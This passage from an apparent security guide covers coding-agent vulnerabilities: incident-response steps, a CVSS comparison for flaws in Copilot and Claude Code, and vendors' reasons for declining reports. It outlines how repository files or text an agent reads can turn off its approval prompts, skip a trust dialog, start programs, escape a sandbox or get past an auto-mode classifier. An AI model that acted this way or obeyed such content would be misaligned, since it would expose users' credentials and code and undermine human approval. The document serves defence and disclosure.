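4. **Remove the change and anything like it.** Check the hooks, MCP server entries, editor tasks and shell start-up files of every agent, and restore them from a known good copy. Rebuild the machine if an unknown program may have run.
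5. **Replace the credentials that the machine could reach.** Do this from a clean machine. VentureBeat notes that new tokens don't end an attack while the hook remains, because the hook could steal those as well.
6. **Review what the agent did after the change.** Start with the actions that ran without a person's approval, and check whether any commit carried the setting to other machines.
7. **Close the route and repeat the tests.** Add the case to the matrix if it wasn't there.

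If someone is already abusing a credential, the team should revoke it at once from another machine, but shouldn't enter the replacement on the affected machine until step 4 is complete.

An empty log doesn't prove that nothing happened. Utevsky points out that a program in a project's configuration can run before the user has typed anything, and advises replacing credentials on machines that have run Claude Code without protection on untrusted repositories.

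### How to rate a finding

Most public advisories use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns a list of judgments about a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. Versions 3.1 and 4.0 are both in use, and their scores aren't interchangeable.

| Flaw | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-53773: Copilot could turn off its own prompts | 7.8, from Microsoft | No score in the record |
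| CVE-2026-33068: a project file could skip the trust dialog | 8.8, from NVD | 7.7, from GitHub |
| CVE-2026-25725: sandboxed code could create a settings file | 10.0, from NVD | 7.7, from GitHub |

The Copilot flaw ranks last on version 3.1 scores alone, although comparing only the scores from Microsoft and GitHub would put it first, at 7.8 against 7.7.

Version 3.1 adds two values, one for how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and one for its impact, then rounds up the sum. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, gives the Copilot flaw 1.8 for exploitability and 5.9 for impact. GCVE (2026) gives the trust dialog flaw the same impact value but 2.8 for exploitability. The values differ only because Microsoft classed its flaw as a local attack and NVD classed the other as a network attack, although in both cases hostile text or files can come from the internet and the harm occurs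 on the user's machine. If Microsoft had chosen "network", its flaw would also have scored 8.8.

The 10.0 for CVE-2026-25725 reflects two further judgments. GCVE (2026) shows that NVD recorded no need for user interaction, which raises exploitability to 3.9. NVD also decided that the attack crosses from one security domain into another, here from the sandbox to the host. That raises the impact to 6.0 and multiplies the sum by 1.08. With less rounding, the calculation is

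1.08 × (6.05 + 3.89) ≈ 10.7,

which the scale caps at 10.0.

GitHub's 7.7 comes from different answers. GitHub recorded a special condition for the attack, presumably that the settings file must be missing. Version 4.0 records such conditions in a field called attack requirements, which Tenable describes as new. Version 3.1 has no such field, and under its guidance, scorers assume the vulnerable configuration if it is a reasonable one. GitHub also recorded passive user interaction, which fits the user's restart of Claude Code, and no effect on a "subsequent system". According to the Eclipse Foundation, the "subsequent system" concept replaced the older question about crossing a boundary.

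The two scores differ partly because of the scale versions and partly because of the scorers' judgments. Version 3.1 also covers user interaction, and NVD could have counted the restart, which would have given 9.6. If it had also treated the sandbox and the host as one domain, the score would have been 8.8. GitHub's scoring of the restart is more convincing, but its scoring of the subsequent system is hard to reconcile with a sandbox escape. The true severity probably lies between the two scores, and anyone quoting one should give the version and the scorer.

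A separate system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the chance that somebody will exploit a flaw within 30 days, which these severity scores don't measure. It gave the Copilot flaw about 12 percent in June 2026 and the trust dialog flaw about 0.12 percent in May. The Copilot flaw's estimate was therefore about 100 times as high, although its severity score was lower.

A team testing its own setup needs to know which failures to fix first more than it needs a numerical severity score for each. A failure deserves immediate attention if text the agent reads could trigger it, the changed setting survives a restart, and the new value turns off approvals or starts a program outside the sandbox. A failure that still requires an informed person's approval can wait. Priority also depends on the credentials and code on the machine, because the same failure does much less damage in an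 empty container.

### Why vendors decline some reports

A vendor may confirm that a behavior exists but decide that it isn't a vulnerability, most commonly because the user has already trusted the folder. Anthropic gave this reason for declining Utevsky's report on MCP servers that a project both defines and approves. In Anthropic's view, a program that runs before the trust dialog violates the security boundary, while one that runs afterwards is part of what the user accepted. Anthropic therefore treated the skipped dialog as a flaw.

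Utevsky accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but argues that the dialog doesn't tell users what they are accepting. Most people would think "trust this folder" refers to the code inside it, not to a program that starts immediately and can read files anywhere in their account. Wiz gave a similar answer about misleading file names. The objection is sound, and a vendor could address it without moving the boundary by listing the programs that will start in the dialog, as Gemini CLI does for MCP servers.

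Cursor gave a different reason for declining a report that opening a repository could run a program stored in it. According to Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*, Cursor says that customers share responsibility for security and must assess the repositories they open, and that the report fell outside its bug bounty program. Mindgard replies that users can take responsibility only for decisions the software shows them, and here they saw no warning. Cursor's folder trust feature was also off by default. The bounty rules only determine who gets paid, so customers may still need a repair for a flaw the program excludes. Cursor conceded that it should have told Mindgard its decision directly.

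A third reason is that the vendor never promised the feature would provide security. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that, in Johann Rehberger's paraphrase, Anthropic responded to a report on auto mode by calling the mode a convenience with a best-effort classifier behind it. Rehberger similarly concludes that the real boundary has to be operating-system isolation and control over network access. The argument is fair as long as vendors don't present the classifier to users as a replacement for those measures.

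A report's status is therefore poor evidence of whether a product is safe. Cursor and xAI, which makes the coding agent Grok Build, each closed one of Manifold's reports on the Git flaws as a duplicate. Cursor patched the flaw. In xAI's case, the earlier report had been dismissed as merely informative, and the flaw was still open in September. A team should keep a declined finding in its test matrix and block the behavior where it can. For the MCP behavior that Utevsky reported, an administrator can set `enableAllProjectMcpServers` to `false` in Claude Code's managed settings and list the permitted servers there.
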